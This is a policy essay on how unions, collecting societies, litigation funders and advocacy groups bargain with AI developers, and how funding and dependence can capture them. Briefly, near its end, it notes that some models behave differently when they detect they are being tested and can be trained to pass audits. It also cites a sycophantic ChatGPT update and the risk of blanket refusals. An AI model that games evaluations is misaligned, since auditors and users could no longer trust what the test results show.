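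The arrests didn't prove that any particular composer had committed a crime, and the rules allowed some night-time royalties. There is stronger evidence that SGAE's governance failed. In 2019 CISAC, the international confederation, expelled SGAE for a year because it hadn't carried out reforms, including fairer distribution and better controls on conflicts of interest.

In Germany, VG Wort collects money for authors and publishers of texts, mostly from levies on copying. For decades it openly gave publishers a fixed share, typically between 30 and 50 per cent. Martin Vogel, an author and judge, sued, and in April 2016 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that VG Wort could pay only people who held the relevant rights. Publishers had no such rights, so they could claim a share only if authors had given them one. VG Wort had to ask publishers to repay roughly €100 million. Later that year, a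 Berlin court ruled against the payments that GEMA, a music collecting society, made to music publishers.

Publishers had helped to run VG Wort and vote on its rules, so authors had good reason to complain. But many authors' organisations had supported sharing the money with publishers, because they thought the two groups would bargain better together. Parliament largely agreed, and a 2021 law restored the publishers' share while guaranteeing authors at least two-thirds unless the society's rules say otherwise. The courts' finding that the earlier payments were unlawful is weaker evidence of capture than it first appears, because some of the authors who lost money had wanted the arrangement.

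### Who pays for the lawsuit

A litigation funder pays for a case in return for a share of the winnings, and may disagree with the claimant about when to settle. The funder Burford put about $140 million into price-fixing claims that Sysco, a food distributor, had brought against meat companies. In 2022 Sysco wanted to settle some of the claims, but Burford thought the amounts were too low and got arbitrators to block the deals. Sysco eventually handed its claims to a Burford affiliate. A small foundation suing an AI developer would probably find it even harder to resist its funder than Sysco did, since Sysco is a large company with its own lawyers.

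In a British case, by contrast, a litigation funder failed to block a settlement it opposed. Walter Merricks, a former ombudsman, sued Mastercard over card fees on behalf of about 44 million people, in a claim once valued at £14 billion. After losing several important rulings, he agreed to settle for £200 million. His funder, Innsworth, which had a strong interest in holding out for more, objected and began arbitration against him. Mastercard promised to cover up to £10 million of his liability to Innsworth, so Merricks was relying on the company he had sued to protect him from his own funder. The Competition Appeal Tribunal approved the settlement in 2025 and set aside £100 million for the class.

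A less visible conflict of interest can arise when settlement money goes to charities instead of class members. American courts sometimes allow this, a practice called *cy pres*, when paying each member would cost too much. Facebook settled a privacy case this way after its Beacon feature showed users' purchases to their friends. About $6.5 million of the $9.5 million settlement went to a new privacy foundation, and one of its three directors was Facebook's head of public policy. His two roles were a plain conflict of interest, though they don't prove that he steered any grant. An appeals court upheld the deal in 2012 and treated Facebook's say over the money as an ordinary result of negotiation.

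A similar settlement with Google improved after people objected. Google agreed to pay $8.5 million for passing users' search terms to other websites. After legal fees, the money would have gone to six organisations, including universities that the class lawyers had attended. The 129 million class members would have received nothing. Objectors took the case to the Supreme Court, which sent it back in 2019 without deciding whether such settlements are fair. Google later agreed to pay $23 million, and class members could claim a share.

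Privacy groups that receive grants from settlements are among those best placed to criticise a weak settlement. A group that expects a grant has a reason not to criticise, and staying quiet leaves no evidence.

### Unions that take AI companies' money

Company money can corrupt a union. Between 2009 and 2016, Fiat Chrysler executives gave United Auto Workers officials more than $3.5 million, much of it through a training centre that the company funded and ran jointly with the union. One executive admitted wanting to keep the union's leaders "fat, dumb and happy". The company pleaded guilty in 2021 and paid a $30 million fine. The guilty pleas established the payments and their purpose, but not how much the payments changed any contract.

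US law makes it a crime for an employer to pay the representatives of its own employees, with some exceptions. The ban generally doesn't stop an AI developer from funding a teachers' union, because the developer doesn't employ the teachers.

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which has 1.8 million members, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction to train 400,000 teachers over five years. Microsoft is providing $12.5 million of its $23 million budget, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000, according to World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), which is hostile to the deal. OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) says $2 million of its share is engineering help, computing and technical advice. Teachers and course developers also get priority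 access to OpenAI's technology.

Critics think the companies are buying customers. Route Fifty's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech's bottom line?* (2025) reports that the education writer Audrey Watters called the academy a "storefront" for Microsoft's tools. Another critic compiled the union's dealings with technology companies from public sources in *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025) and found that neither the contracts nor a full account of the money was public. In 2024 the union's delegates voted to engage with technology developers, but the resolution didn't mention Microsoft.

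The union replies that it approached the companies, and that teachers need some control over a technology that is coming anyway. Rob Weil, its research director, told Route Fifty that developers must accept training that doesn't favour particular products if they want to take part. OpenAI's gift of credits for its own models makes it harder to keep the training neutral, even if the trainers are sincere.

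The money comes to about $2.56 a year for each AFT member, so the union could easily survive without it, but the academy probably couldn't, at least at its planned size. Any capture would therefore most likely begin in the academy's training courses.

The union's public demands have become tougher since the money arrived. In May 2026 its president, Randi Weingarten, called for a tax on large technology companies, a ban on AI tools that elementary school pupils use directly, and teacher training developed by the federal government independently of AI developers. *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) reports Weingarten as saying that the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the academy's curriculum, but were slower to accept its safety standards because they would have to change their products. Weingarten arranged the funding,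 so her statement about the curriculum is weak evidence that the union is independent. The demands are better evidence, because a captured union would be unlikely to ask for a tax on its donors.

In September 2026, the union and Microsoft announced a safety and privacy standard for schools. The standard bars Microsoft from training models on student data and lets schools seek damages for violations, according to *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026). The World Socialist Web Site objects that Microsoft funds the academy acting for the schools in the deal, and that no teachers voted on it. It also reports that the standard expires after two years and excludes general products such as Microsoft 365 and Copilot, which schools use every day.

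The two accounts differ on whom the standard covers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Gioino that from 1 November it would automatically protect every district the company works with. The World Socialist Web Site says districts have to ask. In December, Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools* described terms that districts could add to their contracts and reported that about two dozen had shown interest, which fits the critics' account better.

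Microsoft also had its own reasons to make a deal, since New York and Los Angeles, the country's two largest school districts, had just restricted AI in classrooms. The children's advocacy group Fairplay praised the privacy terms but worried that the agreement would persuade politicians that they didn't need to legislate (Verghese 2026, *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft*). Anthropic signed its own binding agreement in November (AFT 2026). The union has an obvious conflict of interest, but there is no good evidence that the money made it ask for less. Publishing the contracts and the training materials would let outsiders check.

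The AFL-CIO, the federation the AFT belongs to, made a different kind of deal with Microsoft in December 2023. Microsoft's announcement (2023) mentions no cash payment to the federation. Microsoft agreed to teach union leaders about AI, hold meetings between workers and its developers, and work with the federation on policies for training and apprenticeships. It doesn't have to follow the advice it gets at the meetings. It also agreed to a framework for staying neutral when its employees try to unionise.

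In The Chief-Leader's *AFL-CIO to workers*, the labour writer Robert Ovetz accused the federation of capitulating. He argued that it had agreed not to oppose AI in exchange for Microsoft's neutrality, and had gained little. At that point one group of 376 workers, about 0.17 per cent of Microsoft's staff, had organised under a neutrality agreement, and they had no full contract. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, defended the partnership as a way to give workers a larger role in designing the technology.

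Microsoft's announcement contains no promise by the federation to stop opposing AI, so Ovetz was inferring a bargain. The federation's later conduct doesn't fit such a bargain very well. Shuler spoke at an assembly in September 2026 that even the World Socialist Web Site describes as an alliance against AI. Unions in the federation also supported *The New York Times* in its case against OpenAI and Microsoft.

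In 2022, the Communications Workers of America (CWA) asked the Federal Trade Commission to "closely scrutinize" Microsoft's $68.7 billion purchase of the game company Activision Blizzard. It came out in favour of the purchase after getting a neutrality agreement from Microsoft, according to Kerr (2022), in *Labor union CWA informs FTC it will support Microsoft's purchase of Activision*. CWA reported that it later filed a court brief supporting Microsoft and that the AFL-CIO joined the brief.

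That is proven influence, but it may not be capture. CWA said it had worried about Microsoft's power over wages and had sought neutrality because unionised workers could bargain against that power. Unions exist to trade support for concessions, provided their members benefit. Neutrality helps workers who want a union and brings the union more dues. People who buy games had their own interest in whether the merger went ahead, and the union had no mandate to give that up for them.

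Construction unions have an even more direct reason to side with AI companies. Microsoft offers their members free AI courses and credentials, and union leaders think their support could make residents less sceptical of data centres (Axios, *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom*, 2026). Data centres bring building work, while AI threatens other jobs (Bomey, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, 2026). An electricians' union that supports a data centre may be representing its members well. But some union leaders who embrace AI face opposition from their own members (Arria, *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, 2026).

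### When one customer pays the bills

An intermediary can also come to depend on an AI company for its ordinary income, even if it receives no gifts. Suppose a collecting society keeps 15 per cent of what it collects and needs €3 million a year to operate. One developer pays €25 million a year and the other payers together pay €5 million, so the society keeps €4.5 million. If the developer leaves, the society keeps only €750,000 and has to close or shrink. It could still cover its costs if the developer paid only €15 million, so its managers may accept a price cut that its members would rather fight.

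Access Copyright, which licenses the copying of books and articles in Canada, lost its main customers. Most schools outside Quebec stopped paying in 2013, after changes to Canadian copyright law. Universities left too, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the society couldn't force its tariff on institutions that chose not to take a licence. Its payments to authors and publishers fell by almost 80 per cent, and it had to cut back heavily. The society had fought its largest customers in court for years, so depending on them hadn't made it compliant. But that dependence left authors with very little when the society lost.

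Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for users' privacy, but its main customer is Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. When the US government asked a court to ban such payments, Mozilla sided with Google. Its finance chief testified in 2025 that Google supplied about 85 per cent of Firefox's revenue and that losing this money could be disastrous. Mozilla had a respectable argument, since the collapse of Firefox would leave users with fewer browsers, but nobody can tell what position it would have taken if it had a hundred smaller customers instead.

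### Which remedies work

Judges can cut a fee, as the judge in the Anthropic case did, but they may miss problems that nobody brings to them. In 2016 a Boston judge approved about $75 million in fees from a $300 million settlement with the bank State Street. *The Boston Globe* then found signs that law firms had counted the same hours twice. The judge appointed an investigator, who found that $4.1 million had gone to a Texas lawyer who had done no work on the case. The judge reduced the fees to $60 million in 2020. Because both sides usually want the judge to approve a settlement, fee review works best when the court pays somebody to argue against the fee request.

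Audits and published accounts catch missing money more easily than unfair rules, because an auditor can confirm that a society followed its distribution plan without asking who wrote the plan. European law already requires collecting societies to publish audited annual reports. But VG Wort's published rules gave publishers a share of its payouts for decades, and it took a lawsuit to end the practice.

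A cap on each member's votes deals with that problem more directly. If 50 of a society's 1,000 members earn two-thirds of the money and votes are proportional to earnings, those 50 control every decision. If they were capped at five votes each and the other 950 members had one each, the 50 would hold 250 of 1,200 votes, or about 21 per cent. But a majority made up of occasional songwriters could then vote themselves money that professionals had earned. There is little direct evidence on how well caps work.

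There is better evidence that wider elections can remove entrenched leaders. Convention delegates used to choose the United Auto Workers' president, and one faction had held power for more than 70 years. After the bribery scandal, members voted to elect the president directly, and in 2023 they narrowly chose a challenger, Shawn Fain, who led a successful strike that autumn. Elections didn't end misconduct, though. In 2025 a court-appointed monitor found that Fain had retaliated against another officer.

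Funding disclosure helps most when members can act on it. The AFT accepted more than $7 million from the Gates Foundation between 2009 and 2014, then ended the arrangement after members objected, according to *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25*. Disclosure can backfire when people can't check the advice they get. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more if the guess was too high exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough.

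Victims and prosecutors can enforce fiduciary duties after a breach. American union officers have owed such duties by statute since 1959, but this didn't prevent the car workers' scandal. Like the duty of fair representation, fiduciary duties are also of little use against an honest but timid representative.

Dissatisfied members can move to a rival intermediary, but splitting the group reduces its bargaining power. In the earlier example of a model worth √n, 9,000 of the 10,000 contributors could together threaten a loss of 68.4. If they divide into two equal groups and the developer bargains with each on the assumption that the other will stay, each group can threaten a loss of only 25.8. The total is 51.7, about a quarter less than they could threaten together. Rivalry also causes Coffee's reverse auction, because the company can choose which rival to deal with.

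Intermediaries can instead compete for the mandate before bargaining starts. Rival Dutch organisations ask a judge to let them lead a claim, and American workers can vote between two unions. The losers can't undercut the winner, but the possibility of being replaced gives the winner a reason to bargain well only if the group can hold another contest later. Union members can usually vote again, whereas a class settlement is normally final.

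## Bargaining over how AI systems behave

Even an independent representative may win money without changing the AI system. The authors' $1.5 billion settlement did not change how Claude answers, and the judge overruled class members who asked for source credits or a licensing scheme.

A group needs five things to change how an AI system behaves. Its demand needs to be specific enough to test, since nobody can tell whether a company has kept a promise to be responsible. The group also needs to be able to threaten the company with a loss if it refuses. A contract or court order needs to bind the company to its commitment, so that it can't drop it when its plans change. Somebody outside the company needs enough access to check whether it complies. Finally, the penalty for breaking the commitment needs to leave the company worse off than keeping it would.

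Promises about how a chatbot behaves are much harder to check than payments, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a developer promises that its chatbot will give dangerous advice in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations about self-harm. An auditor who runs n test conversations and sees no failures can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so she needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure to confirm the promise. A claim that something is impossible is far easier to test, because one failure refutes it.

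### How one video undid xAI's defence

The Dutch foundation Offlimits used this in its case over Grok, xAI's chatbot. In late December 2025, users of the social network X became able to edit other people's photos with Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 20,000 of the images Grok produced. It estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026).

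The companies added filters in January, and in early March their lawyers categorically denied that Grok could still undress real people. On 9 March, the day the two sides met, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man and got a video of him undressing. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) treats that video as good reason to doubt the filters. The judge also noted that the companies said it was impossible for Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, while arguing that nobody could technically guarantee 100 per cent compliance. The companies argued that users make the images and Grok is only a tool, but the judge replied that xAI controls what the tool can do.

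Offlimits didn't have to name its supporters or show how many people it represented, because it was acting in the public interest and asked for no damages. The order bans child sexual abuse material and sexual images in which people living in the Netherlands are undressed without their explicit consent. xAI must also explain to Offlimits in writing how it has complied. Each of the three companies in the case risks a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

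The order is weaker on access. Offlimits gets a letter and has to keep testing Grok from outside to check the letter's claims. Some of those tests may be illegal. The companies told the court they hadn't tried prompts that mention children's ages, because the law prohibits it.

The daily penalty also rewards xAI little for partial success. If Grok received a million relevant requests a day and its filters missed one in 100,000, it would still make ten banned images a day. xAI would owe €100,000 a day, the same as for 10,000 images, and nothing more after it reached the cap in 100 days. A penalty for each image would give xAI a reason to keep improving the filters.

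### Terms that other groups have won

Attorneys general obtained much better access from Meta in August 2026, when they settled their claims over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram. The settlement covers social media rather than an AI model, but an AI agreement could include similar terms. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit that teenagers can't turn off without a parent's permission, and a default block between midnight and 6 am. Most of the terms last ten years. The states had strong leverage because a jury trial had begun less than ten days earlier.

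*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta and a committee of attorneys general must agree on an independent auditor, who can inspect Meta's systems, raw data and internal documents. Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but it doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, points out that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents would have to trust the attorneys general to read them carefully.

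In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have sued to stop OpenAI from restructuring. Both allowed the restructuring after the company promised roughly a quarter of its assets to its non-profit, according to CalMatters (2026). OpenAI also accepted that a safety committee could halt the release of a model, but that term doesn't specify what a model must or mustn't do, so outsiders can't test whether OpenAI's models comply.

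Limits on workplace software can be easier to test. iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, had set its recruitment software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant exposed this by sending two applications that differed only in the date of birth, and got an interview as the younger person. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 and to let the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission monitor it if it hired in the United States again. Two applications were enough because somebody had written the rule into the software. If a model had learned to score older people slightly lower, it might have taken hundreds of paired applications to show it.

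Employees often have access that consumers lack, because they see a system operating every day. The journalists who got Politico to switch off two AI tools could read the output themselves, and they had a contract and an arbitrator. German works councils can attach conditions to monitoring software before employers introduce it. The Munich court's orders against OpenAI and Suno also restrict outputs, but only to protect particular songs.

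The families who sued Character.AI after their children died or came to harm have less to rely on. The company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025, and two months later it and Google settled with the families, as ArcaMax reported. Neither side published the terms. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warns that the company's limits on minors are voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. If the families bargained for those limits, they would have needed a term requiring any later owner of the chatbot to keep them.

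### Why one group's rule binds everyone

A chatbot's behaviour is harder to divide than money, because the same model usually serves everyone and the other groups have to accept whatever one group wins. If two groups of authors disagree over $100 million, they can split it at any point and each can spend its share as it likes.

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a week with people who sound distressed, and 1,000 of those people are in real danger. The developer can make the chatbot alert a relative when the risk looks high enough. Parents want it to send an alert even when the risk looks low, so that it doesn't miss a child in danger. Adult users want it never to alert anyone. Clinicians want alerts only when the danger is clear, because people stop talking when they fear exposure.

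If parents can sue, the developer expects to pay $10,000 for each person in danger whom the chatbot misses. If adult users can sue, it expects to pay $100 for each needless alert. To keep the example simple, parents can sue over every missed case.

| Rule | People missed | Needless alerts | Cost if only parents can sue | Cost if only adult users can sue | Cost if both can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
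| Alert readily (parents) | 100 | 50,000 | $1 million | $5 million | $6 million |
| Alert in clear danger (clinicians) | 400 | 2,000 | $4 million | $0.2 million | $4.2 million |
| Never alert (adult users) | 1,000 | 0 | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |

If only parents or only adult users can sue, the developer saves money by choosing the rule that group wants. If both can sue, it chooses the rule clinicians want, even though clinicians can't sue. But this depends on the size of the damages. If a needless alert cost the developer less than $62.50, it would choose the parents' rule instead.

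The developer does not have to work out which rule saves the most lives. The parents' rule may also miss more people than estimated, because some users would hide their distress once they knew the chatbot might tell their family.

Adam's Law, a new California statute, gives families a right to sue. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. The law requires a chatbot's operator to alert parents when the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The California State Senate lists grounds for suing that include failures of crisis referral, parental notice and default protections. These grounds mainly penalise operators for doing too little, so an operator unsure whether to alert a parent will probably do so.

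A developer can still treat groups of users differently without training a second model, for example by putting a filter on teenagers' accounts or letting adults choose their own settings. The difficulty is telling which users are minors. Adam's Law requires operators to determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everybody (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

A hypothetical chatbot has 90 million adult users and 10 million users who are minors. If its age checks mistake 5 per cent of adults for minors and 10 per cent of minors for adults, its rules for minors will apply to 4.5 million adults and 9 million minors. A third of the people under those rules will be adults, and 1 million minors will be treated as adults.

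The same problem arises across borders. The Amsterdam order protects only people who live in the Netherlands, but Offlimits (2026) argues that it amounts to a worldwide ban, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photo lives. Few people would object to a worldwide ban on undressing strangers in photos, but more might object if a court in another country restricted what a chatbot could tell them about abortion or a war.

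Competition is another obstacle. A developer can pay a settlement and keep its product the same, but if it limits the product, users may switch to a competitor that doesn't. That may be one reason OpenAI responded to the eight states' lawsuits by calling for industry-wide rules.

About $5.3 billion of Meta's roughly $18 billion settlement is due only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and pay matching sums. Meta would then also tighten its own limits. An AI settlement could include the same kind of condition, but teenagers would have to wait for protection until companies that never signed it agreed to act.

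### OpenAI's deal with Common Sense Media

It matters who negotiates a rule that binds everyone. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to restrict chatbots for children. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises parents, had backed the bill, and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it. Common Sense then drafted a ballot measure that would have imposed similar restrictions, and OpenAI responded with a milder one. Under the terms of both measures, whichever got more votes would prevail.

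Common Sense's ballot measure was a serious threat to OpenAI, which would have had to fight a statewide campaign about child safety. In January 2026 the two organizations merged their measures. The joint version required developers to estimate users' ages, submit to independent audits and stop chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children. CalMatters reported that Common Sense gave up its proposals to keep minors away from chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk and to ban smartphones in schools. The attorney general's office would have enforced the joint measure, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

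Other advocates were angry that Common Sense had negotiated alone. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that two groups complained that the measure defined "severe harms" too narrowly and would shield companies from liability for emotional distress. If voters had approved it, changing it would have required the votes of two-thirds of the legislature. OpenAI abandoned the measure in February. Fairplay (2026) welcomed the decision in a joint statement with the campaign group Encode AI, which said that industry couldn't write its own rules on protecting children.

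The legislature then passed Adam's Law by 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. The joint measure had left enforcement to the attorney general, but Adam's Law lets families sue, so the groups that rejected the private deal ended up with a stronger penalty. The deal may still have helped them, since OpenAI had publicly accepted age checks and audits in January and supported Adam's Law in the autumn.

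### Consultations with no obligation

Even without being threatened, AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic worked on a public constitution for a chatbot with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to shape technology. The constitution is a list of principles that the model uses in training to judge and revise its own answers.

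They recruited about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis to submit 1,127 statements and vote on one another's, casting 38,252 votes in total. The organisers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, kept the ones that had broad support in both of the opinion groups Polis found, and rewrote these as principles.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on making the model accessible to disabled people. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. It found that the two did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and that the public's model showed less bias in nine social categories.

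The experiment showed that a developer can use public votes to build a working model with little loss of ability. But the organisers kept only statements that both groups liked, which left out the disputes that most needed settling. For example, they dropped a statement that AI should put the common good above individual rights. A similar vote on self-harm alerts might produce agreement that chatbots should be kind without resolving the dispute over alerts.

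Anthropic had no obligation to use the results. It kept its own constitution for its commercial models and in 2024 added one principle from the experiment, on respecting the rights of disabled people. Before publishing a much longer constitution in January 2026, it sought comments from outside experts but held no public vote.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It said at the start that it didn't intend the experiments to bind its decisions, at least for the time being. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contentious prompts, and compared their choices with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI chose the questions and interpreted the answers itself, and where people disagreed with the document, it changed some passages and declined to change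 others.

In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The participants read balanced briefings, discussed them in small groups and questioned experts. In 2025 the Stanford lab organised a similar forum on AI agents for several companies, including Meta and Microsoft. The companies agreed to listen, but none had to adopt any of the recommendations.

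In 2009 Facebook, now Meta, promised to follow its users' votes on changes to its policies if 30 per cent of active users took part. In 2012 it proposed abolishing the votes. About 669,000 people voted on the proposal and 88 per cent of them wanted to keep the system, but Facebook had a billion users, so the result would have been binding only if roughly 300 million had voted. Facebook abolished the votes. A binding vote by a random sample of 1,000 users would have given much the same result as a vote by 300 million.

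Consultation can still help a well-meaning company find out what people think, but it gives the public almost no protection against a company that already knows and would rather do something else.

### Conditions in a licence

A group can set conditions when it licenses work that a developer needs. Vincent and colleagues want such deals to include reporting duties as well as limits on later uses. Suppose a group of actors licenses new recordings for a voice model. The licence bans imitations of living performers and sexual content. The developer gives the group's testers an account, reports complaints every three months and pays $50,000 for each confirmed breach. After three breaches the licence ends, and the developer must delete the recordings and withdraw the model. Serpentine's choir licence has no term requiring developers to withdraw models.

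American law makes some of these conditions hard to enforce. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, a federal appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term relates to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. A ban on sexual content might therefore be only a contractual promise, in which case the actors couldn't claim copyright damages. Courts may also refuse to enforce the $50,000 if it looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss.

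An actor has a good claim to stop a model from imitating her voice, but no better claim than anyone else to decide whether it may discuss assisted dying. If every licensor set such limits, a developer with 50 licensors could end up with 50 incompatible lists of forbidden subjects.

### A standing council

A council could represent people who have nothing to license. The European Union already requires many employers to inform and consult their workers' representatives, and a similar law could apply to developers of the largest chatbots. The developer would choose 100 users at random, and a public body would add people who don't use the chatbot but are affected by it. In a workplace, the members would be elected staff. Before any major change to what the model refuses, remembers or reports, the developer would give the council 30 days' notice and its test results. The council could hire experts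 at the developer's expense. The developer would have to answer the council's objections in writing, and a court could suspend a change if the developer skipped these steps.

Developers can fairly object that 30 days' notice is a long time. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT so flattering that it endorsed plainly bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update about three days after release. Compulsory notice would have delayed the repair. It might also have prevented the problem, since some of OpenAI's testers had felt that the new version was slightly off. An exemption for withdrawals and urgent safety fixes, with a review afterwards, would meet most of this objection. A right of veto would be much harder to defend, because the council could then block repairs as well as harmful updates.

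The developers also worry that a council would favour whoever is best organised. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, devoted users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI said that by January 2026 only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. Meanwhile, families were suing the company over deaths that they blamed partly on GPT-4o's overly agreeable responses. Choosing members by lot would make it harder for such a campaign to fill the council with its supporters, but inexperienced members would depend more on the developer's explanations.

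Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Meta's platforms, is the closest thing today to a standing body for such bargaining. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts, but when the board recommends a policy change, Meta only has to reply within 60 days. Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, and the board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily. A council with a binding say over an AI model's individual answers but not over its rules would have the same weakness.

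### A right to seek injunctions

Legislators elsewhere could give approved associations the standing to sue that Offlimits used in Amsterdam. An association would send the developer its test results and allow, say, 14 days to fix the problem. If the problem remained, a judge could order the developer to fix it, set a maximum failure rate, and set a penalty for each failure above that rate. This is the only one of these designs that has already changed the legal duties of a leading chatbot's developer, and it doesn't require the developer's cooperation.

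The main danger of a lawsuit by an association is that the developer can be penalized for harmful answers but not for unhelpful ones. The cheapest way to obey an order against sexual images may be to stop editing photographs of people, even for a user who wants to remove a stranger from a wedding picture. An association that fights abuse has no reason to represent that user. Judges could let other groups join the case and ask for a limit on wrongful refusals. Letting them join would also help when a privacy group and a parents' group want opposite orders on self-harm alerts.

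Detailed orders might hurt small developers most. When California's legislature considered a companion bill to Adam's Law, trade associations called its duties overly prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network said it would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Children's Advocacy Institute thought the bill was too weak. Exempting developers with few users would spare most start-ups, but a companion chatbot with few users can be just as dangerous to a lonely teenager.

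### Auditors the company doesn't choose

All these designs need someone to check compliance, and an auditor who wants a developer to hire them again has a reason to be lenient. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign the auditors at random, set their fees and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this arrangement on industrial polluters in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution. The researchers assigned factories to the two systems at random, so this is strong evidence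 about incentives, although a chatbot's behaviour is much harder to measure than smoke from a chimney.

Adam's Law requires independent audits whose reports are confidential, though the attorney general will publish an annual summary from 2028, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Confidentiality protects trade secrets and keeps dangerous prompts from spreading, but it also prevents parents from comparing chatbots. Publishing each company's failure rates while keeping the prompts secret would work fairly well both for informing parents and for protecting sensitive information.

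A developer can still train its model to pass an auditor's tests. Some models also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, so a good result may be weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. Auditors could get better evidence by reading real conversations, but strangers would then be reading the chats that many users most want to keep private. Removing names helps only partly, because people describing a crisis often give enough detail to be identified.
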